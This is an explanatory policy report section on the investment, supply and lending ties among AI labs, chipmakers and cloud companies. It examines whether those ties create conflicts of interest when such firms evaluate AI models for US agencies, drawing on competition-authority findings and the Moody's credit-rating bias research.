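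OpenAI earns the shares in stages. The first batch vests once AMD has delivered one gigawatt of its MI450 chips, which OpenAI is bound to buy. All 160 million vest only if purchases reach six gigawatts. AMD's share price must also hit targets that rise to $600 for the last batch, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can exercise the warrant. AMD was due to deliver the first gigawatt in the second half of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI signs AMD deal for 6GW of AI GPUs*.

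At $600 a share, the full holding would be worth $96 billion. OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for it, or could give up about 2,700 of the shares instead of paying cash. The warrant therefore works like a very large rebate. If OpenAI earned all the shares, it would receive about $16 billion of AMD stock for each gigawatt it bought.

In the contract, AMD described the warrant as a "material inducement" for OpenAI to sign the supply agreement. OpenAI said when it announced the deal that the purpose was "to further align strategic interests". These statements are unusually good evidence for a contracting officer because both companies put in writing that they wanted their interests to match.

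The warrant would still be unlikely to make OpenAI and AMD affiliates. OpenAI gets no votes or dividends until it exercises the warrant, and exercising it in full would give OpenAI almost a tenth of AMD. Even under the Small Business Administration (SBA) test, shares that depend on years of purchases and a $600 share price might well fall within the exception for speculative conversions.

Purchases by outside firms authorised under the contract also count towards the six gigawatts, so a cloud company that buys AMD chips to serve OpenAI could help OpenAI earn the shares. OpenAI can also transfer the warrant to its own shareholders if holding it might make OpenAI an investment company under US law. It cannot transfer the warrant to AMD's competitors, which would presumably rule out Nvidia.

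If OpenAI bid for an evaluation contract, the FAR's standard ownership provision would not require it to disclose the warrant.

### Broadcom, Oracle and xAI as suppliers

Broadcom helps Google make the TPU chips that Anthropic uses. In October 2025, it also announced a plan with OpenAI to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designed. Broadcom therefore supplies three rival labs.

Broadcom also lends to Anthropic through the $42 billion financing that pays the rent on its equipment. The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash, according to Rijo. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount, its debt would grow by about $3.8 billion in the first year. Broadcom will be repaid only if Anthropic can eventually pay.

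Oracle's relationship with OpenAI is mainly that of a supplier. Press reports in September 2025 put their contract at about $300 billion over roughly five years, or about $60 billion a year. Oracle's total revenue in the year to May 2025 was about $57 billion. If the payments reached that level and the rest of Oracle's business stayed the same size, OpenAI would provide about half of Oracle's revenue. That would put Oracle much closer than Microsoft to the SBA's 70% threshold for economic dependence, though still below it.

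Labs also supply each other. Anthropic rents computing capacity at Colossus, the data-centre complex that xAI built to train Grok, in a deal worth up to $45 billion, according to InterCapital. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so the guaranteed income is much less than $45 billion.

### Microsoft's stake in Anthropic and Amazon's in OpenAI

In November 2025, Microsoft, which owns about 25% of OpenAI, agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion. As part of the same deal, Anthropic promised to buy $30 billion of computing on Azure, Microsoft's cloud, which is twice the two companies' maximum combined investment. Azure runs Claude on chips that Microsoft buys from Nvidia.

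Microsoft also made part of its investment in Anthropic in the February 2026 round. At that round's valuation, $5 billion would have bought about 1.3% of the company. The listing price valued Anthropic at about $1.1 trillion, so any shares Microsoft bought in February had probably at least doubled in value by the listing. Microsoft also bought shares at the listing and resells Claude through Azure.

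Amazon backed Anthropic first and now has ties to OpenAI too. It owns 14.6% of Anthropic. According to press reports in February 2026, it planned to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI. That would be nearly three times the cash it has put into Anthropic, though its Anthropic stake is worth much more than it paid because it invested early. OpenAI had already agreed in November 2025 to buy $38 billion of computing from Amazon's cloud, where it can now also sell its models.

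### The main ties

The table lists the larger ties as of late 2026. A dash doesn't rule out a smaller or unannounced one.

| Investor or supplier | OpenAI | Anthropic | Own models and other labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Equity: $30bn, early 2026, per Tech Times. Guarantees: up to $105bn, August 2026, per Nvidia. Chip supply: November 2025, per Nvidia | Equity: up to $10bn, November 2025, per AllMind. Chip supply: November 2025, per Nvidia | Nemotron models, 2026, per Nvidia. Equity in xAI: December 2024, per xAI |
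| Microsoft | Equity: about 25%, June 2026, per Microsoft. Compute commitment: $250bn, October 2025, per OpenAI. Resale: 2026, per Bloomberg Law | Equity: up to $5bn, and compute commitment: $30bn, November 2025, per AllMind. Resale: 2026, per Lichtenberg | Its own models, May 2026, per NIST |
| Amazon | Equity: up to $50bn, February 2026, per press reports. Compute commitment: $38bn, November 2025, per OpenAI. Resale: allowed since April 2026, per OpenAI | Equity: 14.6%, November 2026, per Lichtenberg. Compute commitment: $110bn, 2026, per Cape Fear Advisors. Chip supply: April 2026, per Anthropic. Resale: 2026, per Lichtenberg | Nova models |
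| Google | Cloud supply: June 2025, per press reports | Equity: 13.4%, November 2026, per Lichtenberg. Compute commitment: $121.3bn, 2026, per Cape Fear Advisors. Chip supply: October 2025, per Anthropic. Resale: 2026, per Lichtenberg | Owns Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini |
| AMD | Chip supply: up to six gigawatts, October 2025, per AMD. OpenAI holds a warrant for AMD shares | – | Equity in xAI: December 2024, per xAI |
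| Broadcom | Chip supply: 10 gigawatts, October 2025, per OpenAI | Loan: $42bn for chip rent, October 2026, per Rijo | Chip supply to Google |
| Oracle | Compute commitment: about $300bn, September 2025, per press reports | – | – |
| xAI | – | Compute rental: up to $45bn, 2026, per InterCapital | Grok models |

### Checking one pair of companies at a time

The FAR's definition of affiliates applies to two companies at a time. The only clear case of control in the table is when a company owns its own AI business, as Google owns Google DeepMind. The officer would probably find no control between the other pairs.

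An officer looking for a company in the table to evaluate a Claude model would have few options. Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic. Broadcom lends it money, and xAI rents computing power to it while selling a rival model. AMD and Oracle have no large tie to Anthropic in the table, but OpenAI, its main rival, is a huge customer of both. If the officer needed to test an OpenAI model instead, every company in the table would be an investor in OpenAI, a supplier to it or, in xAI's case, a competitor.

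An officer who checked only the evaluator and the tested lab would miss such interests. The officer would also have to check the lab's rivals.

A test for control misses the combined effect of financial interests, even when it is applied to the right pairs of companies. Nvidia is OpenAI's shareholder, supplier and future guarantor, so it could lose money in three ways if OpenAI did badly. The SBA can consider such ties together, but it would still be deciding whether Nvidia could control OpenAI, and being exposed to those losses doesn't give Nvidia that power.

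Some interests are held through another company. Microsoft owns about a quarter of OpenAI, so if OpenAI earned all its AMD shares and AMD's stock price reached $600, Microsoft's indirect share would be worth about $24 billion. The FAR's definition includes indirect control, but it would cover this interest only if Microsoft controlled OpenAI. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) might also find the interest too remote to count as a conflict, as it did with KPMG's alliance with Oracle.

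Shared investors don't make the two labs affiliates of each other either. For that, Microsoft, Amazon or Nvidia would have to control both labs, and none of them appears to control even one. Together the three probably own more of OpenAI than the OpenAI Foundation does, but the foundation appoints OpenAI's directors. The three also compete with each other in cloud computing, chips and AI models, so it would be hard for the SBA to justify treating them as a single investor.

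Some of these ties involve sums that are hard to call trivial, although a company could fairly object that they are too small to matter to a business of its size. Microsoft's holding of about 1% in Anthropic is minor beside Microsoft's revenue, which was more than $300 billion in the year to June 2026. But if the holding is worth $10 billion, a 2% change in Anthropic's share price would change its value by $200 million.

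The ties also change quickly. In October 2025, neither Microsoft nor Nvidia had announced an investment in Anthropic, and Amazon had not announced one in OpenAI. An officer who awarded a two-year evaluation contract that month could have checked every pair correctly and still had an out-of-date list by November. The stalled 2025 proposal would have required contractors to report such changes.

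## How have competition authorities judged these same deals?

Competition authorities in the UK and the US have examined Microsoft's ties to OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's ties to Anthropic. They could demand side agreements and internal emails, which a contracting officer would struggle to get. The UK authority concluded that Microsoft had been able to influence OpenAI since 2019, but that Google had no comparable influence over Anthropic.

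Under merger law, competition authorities consider whether an investor can steer a company, because firms that act together may compete less. A contracting officer checking for conflicts of interest needs to know something different, which is whether an evaluator stands to gain from its own report. An investor with no say in a lab can still profit when the lab does well, so a decision that a deal is not a merger is weak evidence that the investor has no conflict of interest.

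### The UK test for material influence

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that brings two businesses under common ownership or control. UK law recognises three levels of control. The highest is a controlling interest. Below that is de facto control, the power to determine a company's policy in practice. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect that policy materially without determining it. "Policy" means how the company behaves in its market, including its strategy and commercial goals.

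When the CMA assesses an investor's influence over a company, it considers their whole relationship, including votes and board seats. An investor with less than 25% of the votes may have material influence if it can block important resolutions because other shareholders rarely turn up to vote. A lender may have such influence if it could threaten to withdraw a loan over a policy it dislikes. The CMA can also consider whether a company would avoid a strategy because it expected a conflict with the investor.

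When the CMA looked at Microsoft's partnership with the French lab Mistral, it explained that a computing or distribution contract can create material influence if it makes the lab so dependent that the supplier can affect the lab's commercial policy. The CMA accepted that Microsoft did not have that influence over Mistral, according to the law firm Weil.

Material influence is much easier to show than what the FAR's test for affiliates requires, which is the power to control. But the CMA can review a deal only if the target's UK turnover also exceeds a threshold (£70 million in 2024) or the two businesses together supply at least 25% of some product or service in the UK. The CMA can refer a completed deal for a full investigation only within four months of the deal's completion or of learning the material facts, whichever is later.

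The CMA reached these decisions on the companies discussed here:

| Deal | Decision | Material influence? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection | September 2024 | Not the issue, since Microsoft took over staff and assets | A merger, but cleared |
| Amazon–Anthropic | September 2024 | Undecided | Below the UK thresholds |
| Alphabet–Anthropic | November 2024 | No | Not a merger |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | March 2025 | Yes, since 2019 | No new change of control |

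### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

The CMA opened its investigation in December 2023, soon after OpenAI fired and rehired Sam Altman. Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since its first investment in 2019, according to the CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025). By then it was too late to review that investment, so the CMA could act only if Microsoft had since gained de facto control.

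OpenAI's account changed during the investigation. It first told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control over it. In September 2024, it made a new submission about Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, and it later gave examples of how Microsoft had used that position, though the CMA blacked out the details. OpenAI was planning its restructuring around that time and had its own reasons to want Microsoft's power reduced, so neither account was impartial.

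The CMA found that Microsoft had few formal governance rights over OpenAI, and that its vetoes were mostly the usual protections for an investor. Under the 2019 and 2021 agreements, Microsoft had been able to appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit parent, but it never did. But internal documents showed that Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy.

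Microsoft had less to do with Altman's return than it had seemed. The CMA thought he might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but Altman himself, OpenAI's executives and its staff also played important parts. A large majority of the staff signed a petition threatening to resign. Altman consulted Microsoft about the new board, but Microsoft's role was not decisive.

Supplying computing to OpenAI gave Microsoft more power over it. OpenAI could get computing only from Microsoft, and its need for computing was growing quickly. The exclusivity affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds. Microsoft relaxed the exclusivity in January 2025 but remained the only supplier for OpenAI's API products.

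The third source was Microsoft's rights over OpenAI's technology and commercial plans. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead. OpenAI later reached a deal with Apple, apparently without objection from Microsoft. OpenAI also decided for itself which models to develop.

The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high degree of material influence" over OpenAI but could not control its policy. It relied particularly on recent changes that had made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. The companies had announced these changes six weeks before the decision, and the result might have been different under the old terms.

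Critics suggested that government pressure on regulators to promote growth may have affected the outcome, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. If they were right, that would cast doubt on the finding that Microsoft lacked de facto control, but not on the finding that it had material influence, which Microsoft had conceded. According to IT Pro's *The CMA just dropped its probe into the Microsoft–OpenAI deal*, Joel Bamford, the CMA official who signed the decision, warned that it was about jurisdiction and did not clear the partnership of competition concerns.

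The decision also discusses provisions that required OpenAI to get consent for some commercial activities, though the CMA blacked out which ones. Under the Small Business Administration (SBA) test for negative control, a veto over ordinary commercial decisions can make an investor an affiliate. Microsoft may therefore have been closer to being OpenAI's affiliate in 2023 than its shareholding suggested. The two companies have rewritten their agreements twice since the decision, and Microsoft has lost most of its exclusivity, so an officer would need to check whether any of these consent rights remain.

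### Google's and Amazon's rights at Anthropic

Google had no votes or board seats at Anthropic, but according to the CMA's *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a side letter gave it the right to consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues. The companies signed the first version of the letter in October 2022, but the CMA learned of these rights only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. Until then, a contracting officer who relied on press reports would have known no more than the CMA did.

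The CMA thought such consultation rights could contribute to material influence but doubted they were enough to establish it. Other investors had the same or similar rights, and their interests did not necessarily match Google's. Google's expertise also gave it little advantage, since Amazon and other shareholders had expertise too.

Anthropic had also avoided depending on one supplier. It bought computing from both Amazon and Google, sold Claude through several channels and raised money from many investors. The CMA reviewed internal documents from Google and Anthropic and found a lot of contact between them, but most of it was technical. It found no evidence that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests. None of the computing, distribution or funding agreements gave Google material influence, for example by requiring Anthropic to get Google's consent before taking a course of action.

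This is better evidence on negative control than Anthropic's public filings, because the CMA could read passages the companies keep confidential. But it covers only the agreements in force in 2024, and Google has since promised Anthropic far more money and computing. The CMA's reasoning probably still holds, because Anthropic continues to buy computing from several suppliers and its founders now have a majority of the votes. A new inquiry would have to examine Google's power to withhold funding if Anthropic misses its revenue targets.

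Amazon had similar consultation rights. According to the CMA's *Summary of phase 1 decision*, Amazon also had the right to be told first about any potential change of control at Anthropic, so that it could make a counteroffer. That right would give Amazon an advantage over other buyers but wouldn't let it block a change of control.

The CMA never decided whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic, which Amazon consistently denied. The CMA's *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) explains that Anthropic's UK turnover was no more than £70 million and that the CMA could not find a product or service for which the two companies reached a 25% share. If Amazon bid to evaluate Claude today, it could truthfully say that the CMA had not found material influence, but the officer should not treat that as a finding in Amazon's favor.

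Anthropic would almost certainly pass the turnover test now, since 1% of its $17.0 billion revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would be enough. A future Amazon investment could therefore get the full review that the 2024 deal did not get.

### When hiring staff counts as a merger

Microsoft's deal with Inflection, a smaller AI developer, had the opposite outcome. In March 2024, Microsoft hired Inflection's core team, including chief executive Mustafa Suleyman, the chief scientist, and several leading engineers and researchers, according to ABC News' *UK competition watchdog clears Microsoft's hiring of AI startup's core staff*. Deals of this type typically combine hiring with a technology licence and a fee, while the startup's owners keep the company.

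The CMA nevertheless treated the deal as a merger. In *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, it found that Microsoft had acquired some of Inflection's assets, but that the deal was unlikely to reduce competition substantially.

Google's large stake in Anthropic did not amount to a merger, but Microsoft's hiring of the people who built Inflection's models did. The FAR's affiliate test could easily miss a tie formed by hiring, because a company that hired away a lab's staff would not control what was left of the lab. Those staff might later evaluate a model they had helped to build, so an officer would have to ask about the evaluators' previous work as well as their employer's shareholdings.

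### What the FTC found in the companies' documents

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied the Microsoft–OpenAI, Amazon–Anthropic and Google–Anthropic partnerships together. In January 2024, it sent compulsory orders to all five companies under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study business practices without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies supplied information until September 2024. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), takes no position on whether the deals were legal.

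FTC staff found that at least one partnership let the cloud company's executives consult with or advise the lab, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. They cautioned that the companies had used their rights to different extents. One person sat on the boards of both Microsoft and OpenAI for more than three years.

The exclusivity terms went further than the public announcements had suggested. At least one lab effectively could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. It also could not offer customers a substantially better model directly. These terms give the cloud company an interest in the release date, because if it tested the model for an agency and recommended a delay, it would be delaying its own sales.

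All three partnerships required the lab to spend money with its investor. Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion with Amazon and at least $3 billion with Google, according to press reports that the FTC cited. FTC staff called this "circular spending" and suggested that it may have been a way for investors to limit their losses.

One cloud company had said publicly that it kept its investment decisions separate from its computing contracts, with different teams handling each. But the internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One listed the opportunity for a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. An officer could use this evidence if a hyperscaler argued that its cloud division had no interest in what happened to its investments.

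Another document supports the suppliers. A cloud company wrote that it would at least recover its spending on equipment if its lab partner defaulted, because it could resell the capacity or use it internally. That weakens the comparison with *Greenleaf*, where the contractor's owner depended on payments from the company his firm supervised. But the commitments were much smaller when the company wrote this. Anthropic has now promised Amazon $110 billion, and Amazon would find it harder to resell that much computing at short notice.

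The cloud companies also received a lot of sensitive information from the labs. At least one could see its partner lab's revenue trends each week, and at least one contract required the lab to share financial and performance data. One cloud company described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for predicting what AI systems would need. Some partners placed engineers in each other's teams. At least one cloud company planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

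This makes a firewall less useful in an evaluation contract. A firewall can stop a hyperscaler's testers from passing a lab's secrets to the hyperscaler's product teams, but those teams may already have some of the secrets through the partnership. It would then be hard to tell whether a product team had learned something from the evaluation or from the partnership.

The FTC had to protect the companies' trade secrets, so its report often attributes a finding to "at least one" partner without saying which. An officer can't treat such a finding as a fact about a particular bidder, but it is a good reason to ask whether the bidder has the same terms.

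Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, voted to publish the report but objected to its last main section, on how the partnerships might affect competition. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), Ferguson called that section speculation and advised people to skip it or read it "with tremendous skepticism". Neither commissioner objected to the findings about the contracts, which Ferguson said added valuable insights. In *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025), the law firm Troutman was unsure how much the report would matter under the Trump administration, but a change in enforcement policy does not make the report's description of the contract terms less accurate.

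### The proposal to make Google sell its Anthropic stake

The Justice Department (DOJ) came closest to undoing one of these deals. After a court found that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, the DOJ and a group of states proposed that Google sell its AI investments, including its stake in Anthropic, and make no new ones.

They withdrew this demand on 7 March 2025. The new proposal would have let Google keep its stakes but required it to tell the government before investing in more AI companies. The plaintiffs said a ban could "cause unintended consequences in the evolving AI space", according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Can Keep Anthropic AI Investment Under Antitrust Plan* (2025). The law firm Mintz (2025) saw the change as the first concrete sign that the Trump administration would take a lighter approach to AI than its predecessor.

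The court ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, supply them with search results and ads, and accept a technical committee to help with enforcement. According to a later DOJ filing, the court refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. Google kept its Anthropic stake and has since added to it.

The plaintiffs originally considered a non-voting stake serious enough to undo. Digiday's *The Rundown* says the ban they first proposed covered investments in Google's rivals in search, advertising and AI. When the plaintiffs dropped the demand, they cited the possible side effects of a ban and did not claim that the stake was harmless. Neither position is a ruling on whether Google could evaluate Claude fairly.

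### Other inquiries and the latest UK action

In January 2024, the European Commission began examining whether EU merger rules covered Microsoft's investment in OpenAI. That June, its competition chief, Margrethe Vestager, said they did not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In February 2024, the French competition authority opened a wider inquiry into generative AI that included the investments in OpenAI and Anthropic.

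The CMA took further action against Microsoft in October 2026, this time over its business software. It proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status", partly because of concerns about bundling and cloud licensing (*UK regulator targets Microsoft's business software over competition concerns*, The News International, 2026). *Microsoft's business software practices under scrutiny by UK markets regulator* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the CMA worries Microsoft makes it too hard for customers to switch. The proposal does not reopen the question of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI.

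### Using the findings in a US contract

If Microsoft bid to evaluate an OpenAI model for a federal agency, the contracting officer could cite the CMA's decision as evidence that the two companies have more than an ordinary commercial relationship. The decision rests on internal documents and Microsoft's own admission, so it is much closer to the "hard facts" that US courts want than to suspicion. The officer could reasonably decide that the relationship is close enough to count as a conflict.

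Microsoft could cite the same decision to argue that OpenAI is not its affiliate, because the CMA looked specifically for de facto control and did not find it. That finding is good evidence for Microsoft but not conclusive, because the FAR also covers control that a company could exercise but doesn't. The decision dates from March 2025 and the partnership has changed a lot since then, so neither side should rely on it too heavily.

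If Google bid to evaluate Claude, the CMA's finding would help the officer much less. Google had no material influence over Anthropic in 2024 and may have none now, but it would gain from a favorable report whether or not Anthropic's managers took its advice.

The officer could also ask bidders the FTC's questions. The FTC ordered the companies to provide every agreement, including side letters, and details of governance rights, regular meetings, exclusivity and privileged access to products. It also asked for everything they had given other governments in related inquiries. To answer that last question fully, a bidder would have to give the officer its CMA submissions, including the parts that the CMA blacked out.

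## Which way would these ties push an evaluator's judgment?

An evaluator that owns shares in several labs and sells them computing power could judge a lab too leniently or too harshly, depending on the size of each interest and on how much business would move to a rival after a bad report. Researchers have found that similar interests biased credit ratings, pollution audits and stock recommendations, though none of those settings is very close to AI testing.

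### Financial interest and control

Ordinary shares usually give an investor both a financial interest (a right to part of the company's profits) and some control (influence over its decisions). *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership* (Salop and O'Brien, 2000) provides a framework for analysing how buying part of a rival affects competition. It treats financial interest and control separately because an investor can have plenty of one and little of the other.

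Suppose two ferry companies serve the same route, and one buys a 25% non-voting stake in the other, which economists call a silent financial interest. If the investor then raises its fares, it loses passengers who would have brought it $100,000 in profit. Some of them switch to the other company, which earns an extra $40,000. The investor gets $10,000 of that through its shares, so raising fares costs it less than before the purchase, and it is more likely to do so. The other company's managers have done nothing differently and may never have spoken to their new shareholder.

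Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are non-voting, so a conflict-of-interest rule based on control does not cover them, even though both companies would make or lose money from a report on Claude.

In the ferry example, the stake changes the investor's own decision. An evaluator likewise decides what goes into its report, so its shares in a lab can affect the report even if it has no power over the lab.

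Economists disagree about how much minority stakes affect competition in practice. Large fund managers own small stakes in many competing companies, which some studies suggest makes those companies compete less. O'Brien and Waehrer (2018), in *The Competitive Effects of Common Ownership*, concluded that these effects were not well established. In a later paper with the same title, O'Brien (2019) described the question of how ownership turns into control as unsettled.

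These doubts matter less for an evaluator. The economists disagree about whether a fund can change how other companies' managers behave, but a hyperscaler that tests a model only has to change its own report to act on its interests. It is still unclear whether a large company's financial interests would influence the engineers who run the tests.

### What a finding is worth to the evaluator

The evaluator's gain or loss from a finding can be written as a sum:

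*Gain or loss = (stake in each lab × change in that lab's value, added up over all the labs) + (change in supply revenue × profit margin)*

The formula multiplies supply revenue by the profit margin because an evaluator that loses an order also saves the cost of filling it. All the inputs in the examples below are invented.

In case one, the evaluator owns 27% of the lab whose model it is testing and earns a 30% margin on the computing it sells to that lab. An adverse finding would cut the lab's value by $20 billion and its purchases of that computing by $10 billion. The evaluator would lose $5.4 billion on its shares and $3 billion in profit on its sales, or $8.4 billion in total, so it has a strong reason to be lenient.

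A $20 billion loss is large but not absurd, since it is less than 2% of Anthropic's value at its stock market listing. Anthropic claims that one adverse decision by the Defense Department cost it billions in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A routine report for one agency would probably do much less damage. But even if it reduced the lab's value by only $200 million and didn't affect cloud purchases, the evaluator would lose $54 million, which could easily be more than the agency paid for the work.

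In case two, the evaluator owns 3% of the tested lab and 27% of its main rival. It also sells the tested lab $1.2 billion of cloud services, again at a 30% margin, and would lose those sales after an adverse finding. The finding would again cut the tested lab's value by $20 billion. The result depends on how much the rival gains:

| Effect on the evaluator | Rival gains $5 billion | Rival gains $2 billion |
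|---|---|---|
| Shares in the tested lab | –$0.60 billion | –$0.60 billion |
| Shares in the rival | +$1.35 billion | +$0.54 billion |
| Profit on cloud sales | –$0.36 billion | –$0.36 billion |
| Total | +$0.39 billion | –$0.42 billion |

The evaluator profits from a harsh judgment if the rival gains more than about $3.6 billion, or 18% of what the tested lab loses. If the rival gains less than that, the evaluator is better off financially being lenient.

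The rival's gain depends heavily on the type of test. When an agency choosing between several labs' chatbots rejects one, most of the lost business should go to the other labs. But if the evaluator finds a danger that other strong models probably share, customers may become wary of the rival too. If the rival lost $2 billion in value instead of gaining it, the evaluator in case two would lose $1.5 billion. The same shareholdings could therefore give a company a reason to be harsh in a purchase and lenient in a safety test. An officer can't tell the direction of the bias from a list of shareholdings alone.

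The rival may also need more computing power to serve its new customers. If it bought an extra $1.2 billion of cloud services from the evaluator at the same margin, the evaluator's cloud profits would not fall. The evaluator would then break even if the rival's value rose by only about $2.2 billion.

A supplier to all the labs has much less reason to care which of them wins. Suppose a chip company sells $100 billion of chips a year to the labs and their cloud providers, at a 60% margin. If customers switch from one lab to another because of a report, the chip company's sales stay about the same. If the whole industry cancels 5% of its orders because of the report, the chip company loses $3 billion in profit. The company would therefore prefer its testers to find faults specific to one model, and has reason to favor leniency on anything that could reduce demand for AI in general. Nvidia is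 the closest to this position, although its shareholdings and guarantees also give it an interest in particular labs.

### Reasons an investor might still be fair

A long-term shareholder would also suffer if it hid a fault that later caused an accident. Suppose that in case one, a fault left out of the report has a 40% chance of being discovered later, and would cost the evaluator twice as much then as if it had reported the fault. Hiding the fault costs the evaluator $6.7 billion on average, which is still less than the $8.4 billion cost of reporting it. If the chance of discovery rose above 50%, the evaluator would do better by reporting the fault.

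An evaluator that has invested in a lab might do best by telling the lab about a fault privately, so that the lab could fix it before anyone else found out. Such an evaluator can therefore want thorough testing and still have a reason to give the government an incomplete account, so its skill at testing is weak evidence that its report will be frank.

These sums could influence a hyperscaler's evaluations even though they are small relative to its value. The $8.4 billion in case one is less than 0.3% of the value of a $3 trillion company, whose market value can move by more than that in a day. Hyperscalers can also argue that a chief executive would be foolish to risk a fraud investigation for so little. But an evaluator can be lenient without committing fraud. It can describe a borderline result as acceptable, or run fewer tests in an area where it expects trouble, at very little risk to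 itself. The sum is also large to the managers who look after the lab's account, since losing $10 billion of orders could ruin their year.

Rivalry can push an evaluator's judgment the other way, because most of these companies also sell their own models, and the formula leaves out those sales. In case one, some of the lab's customers might switch to the evaluator's models, but at a 30% margin the evaluator would need $28 billion of new sales to make up for its losses. Rivalry is therefore unlikely to cancel out the effect of a large stake, though it could easily outweigh that of a small one.

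### Credit ratings and the owners of Moody's

The closest evidence on shareholdings comes from credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. Moody's, one of the two largest agencies, became a listed company in 2000. From 2001 to 2010, Warren Buffett's company Berkshire Hathaway and the fund manager Davis Selected Advisors together owned about 23.5% of it. Both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated.

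Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, tested whether Moody's favored companies tied to its owners. They compared its ratings with those that S&P, its closest competitor, gave the same bonds. A bond's risk should affect both agencies' ratings, so a gap that appeared only for these companies would suggest favoritism.

In the sample of 9,550 new bonds, Moody's ratings averaged 0.467 notches higher than S&P's on bonds from companies in which the two owners had important holdings, after allowing for other differences between the bonds. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from Aa2 to Aa1, and saved the average borrower about $400,000 a year in interest. When both agencies made the same downgrade to one of these companies' existing bonds, Moody's took 71 days longer, but the timing of upgrades did not differ significantly.

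Moody's had not favored the same companies before its listing, when the two investors did not yet have this relationship with it. This is evidence against the possibility that Berkshire simply chose good companies, whose quality Moody's recognized before S&P did. Kedia and colleagues also found no sign that the favored companies were less likely to default than S&P's ratings implied, or that investors learned more from Moody's rating changes for these companies than for others. The gap between the two agencies' ratings was wider for Berkshire, which owned more of Moody's than Davis did, and for bonds near the boundary of investment grade, where a better rating is worth most.

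*Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later preprint, also reports persistent rating inflation for companies tied to Berkshire. It uses a different method, comparing their ratings after 2000 with an estimate of what those ratings would have been if Moody's had not gone public. The published version of *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) found only weak evidence that S&P favored companies tied to its parent's owners. S&P's parent had a large shareholder for much less time than Moody's did.

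A hyperscaler that owns part of a lab it tests has a more direct interest than Moody's did, because the hyperscaler itself gains or loses money on its shares. The companies that Moody's rated were owned in part by its shareholders, not by Moody's itself, so any bias had to pass from the shareholders to Moody's and then to its analysts. Meta's stake in the evaluator Scale AI is closer to the Moody's arrangement.

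The study also suggests how a bias could reach employees without anyone giving an order. The two investors' large holdings were public, and a company about to issue bonds had a reason to mention those holdings to Moody's. Former employees testified that after Moody's went public, it rewarded compliant analysts with promotions, bonuses and stock options. Engineers at a hyperscaler can similarly learn from the news that it owns a stake in a lab, and many of them own shares in their employer.

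The findings weaken the argument that a large investor won't care about a small stake. Kedia and colleagues counted a holding as important if it made up at least 0.25% of the investor's portfolio. For a company worth $3 trillion, that would be $7.5 billion, and Google's stake in Anthropic was worth almost 20 times as much at the listing. The comparison is rough because a hyperscaler is not an investment fund. The favoritism also grew with the size of the holding, so any effect may be much weaker for Microsoft, whose stake of about 1% in Anthropic would be close to the threshold.

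### Reputation as a safeguard

Moody's denied any bias, telling the Financial Times that ownership of its shares had "absolutely no bearing" on its ratings and that it had long kept its analysts separate from its commercial business.

Moody's could point out that it downgraded Berkshire, its own largest shareholder, from the top rating, Aaa, to Aa2 in April 2009 (McIntyre 2009, *Buffett & Berkshire*). Ownership evidently did not guarantee a good rating. But other agencies had already put Berkshire on watch for a possible downgrade, which would have made it awkward for Moody's to keep the top rating in place. The downgrade is also compatible with the 71-day delay, since Moody's did eventually downgrade the companies it favored.

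Rating agencies usually answer accusations of bias by saying that their business depends on their reputation. They argue that investors would ignore ratings that were for sale, so an agency would lose more from being caught than it could gain from favoring one company. This argument partly applies to hyperscalers too. If a hyperscaler approved a model that then leaked government secrets, the government might also stop trusting its cloud.

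Reputation did not stop the favoritism at Moody's, though. One explanation, from legal scholar Frank Partnoy, is that regulators had required ratings for many purposes. Banks and insurers needed highly rated bonds to meet capital rules, so they had to use the ratings whether or not they trusted them. AI evaluators could end up in the same position as the rating agencies if the government required approval from one of a few recognised firms.

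Reputation also keeps evaluators honest only if people find out about their mistakes. Anyone can compare bond ratings with later defaults, but it is much harder to check whether a model was "safe enough", particularly if nothing goes wrong for several years or only one company tested it. Kedia and colleagues similarly expected more bias in ratings of complex financial products than in ratings of ordinary bonds, because outsiders knew less about the complex products and often only one agency rated them.

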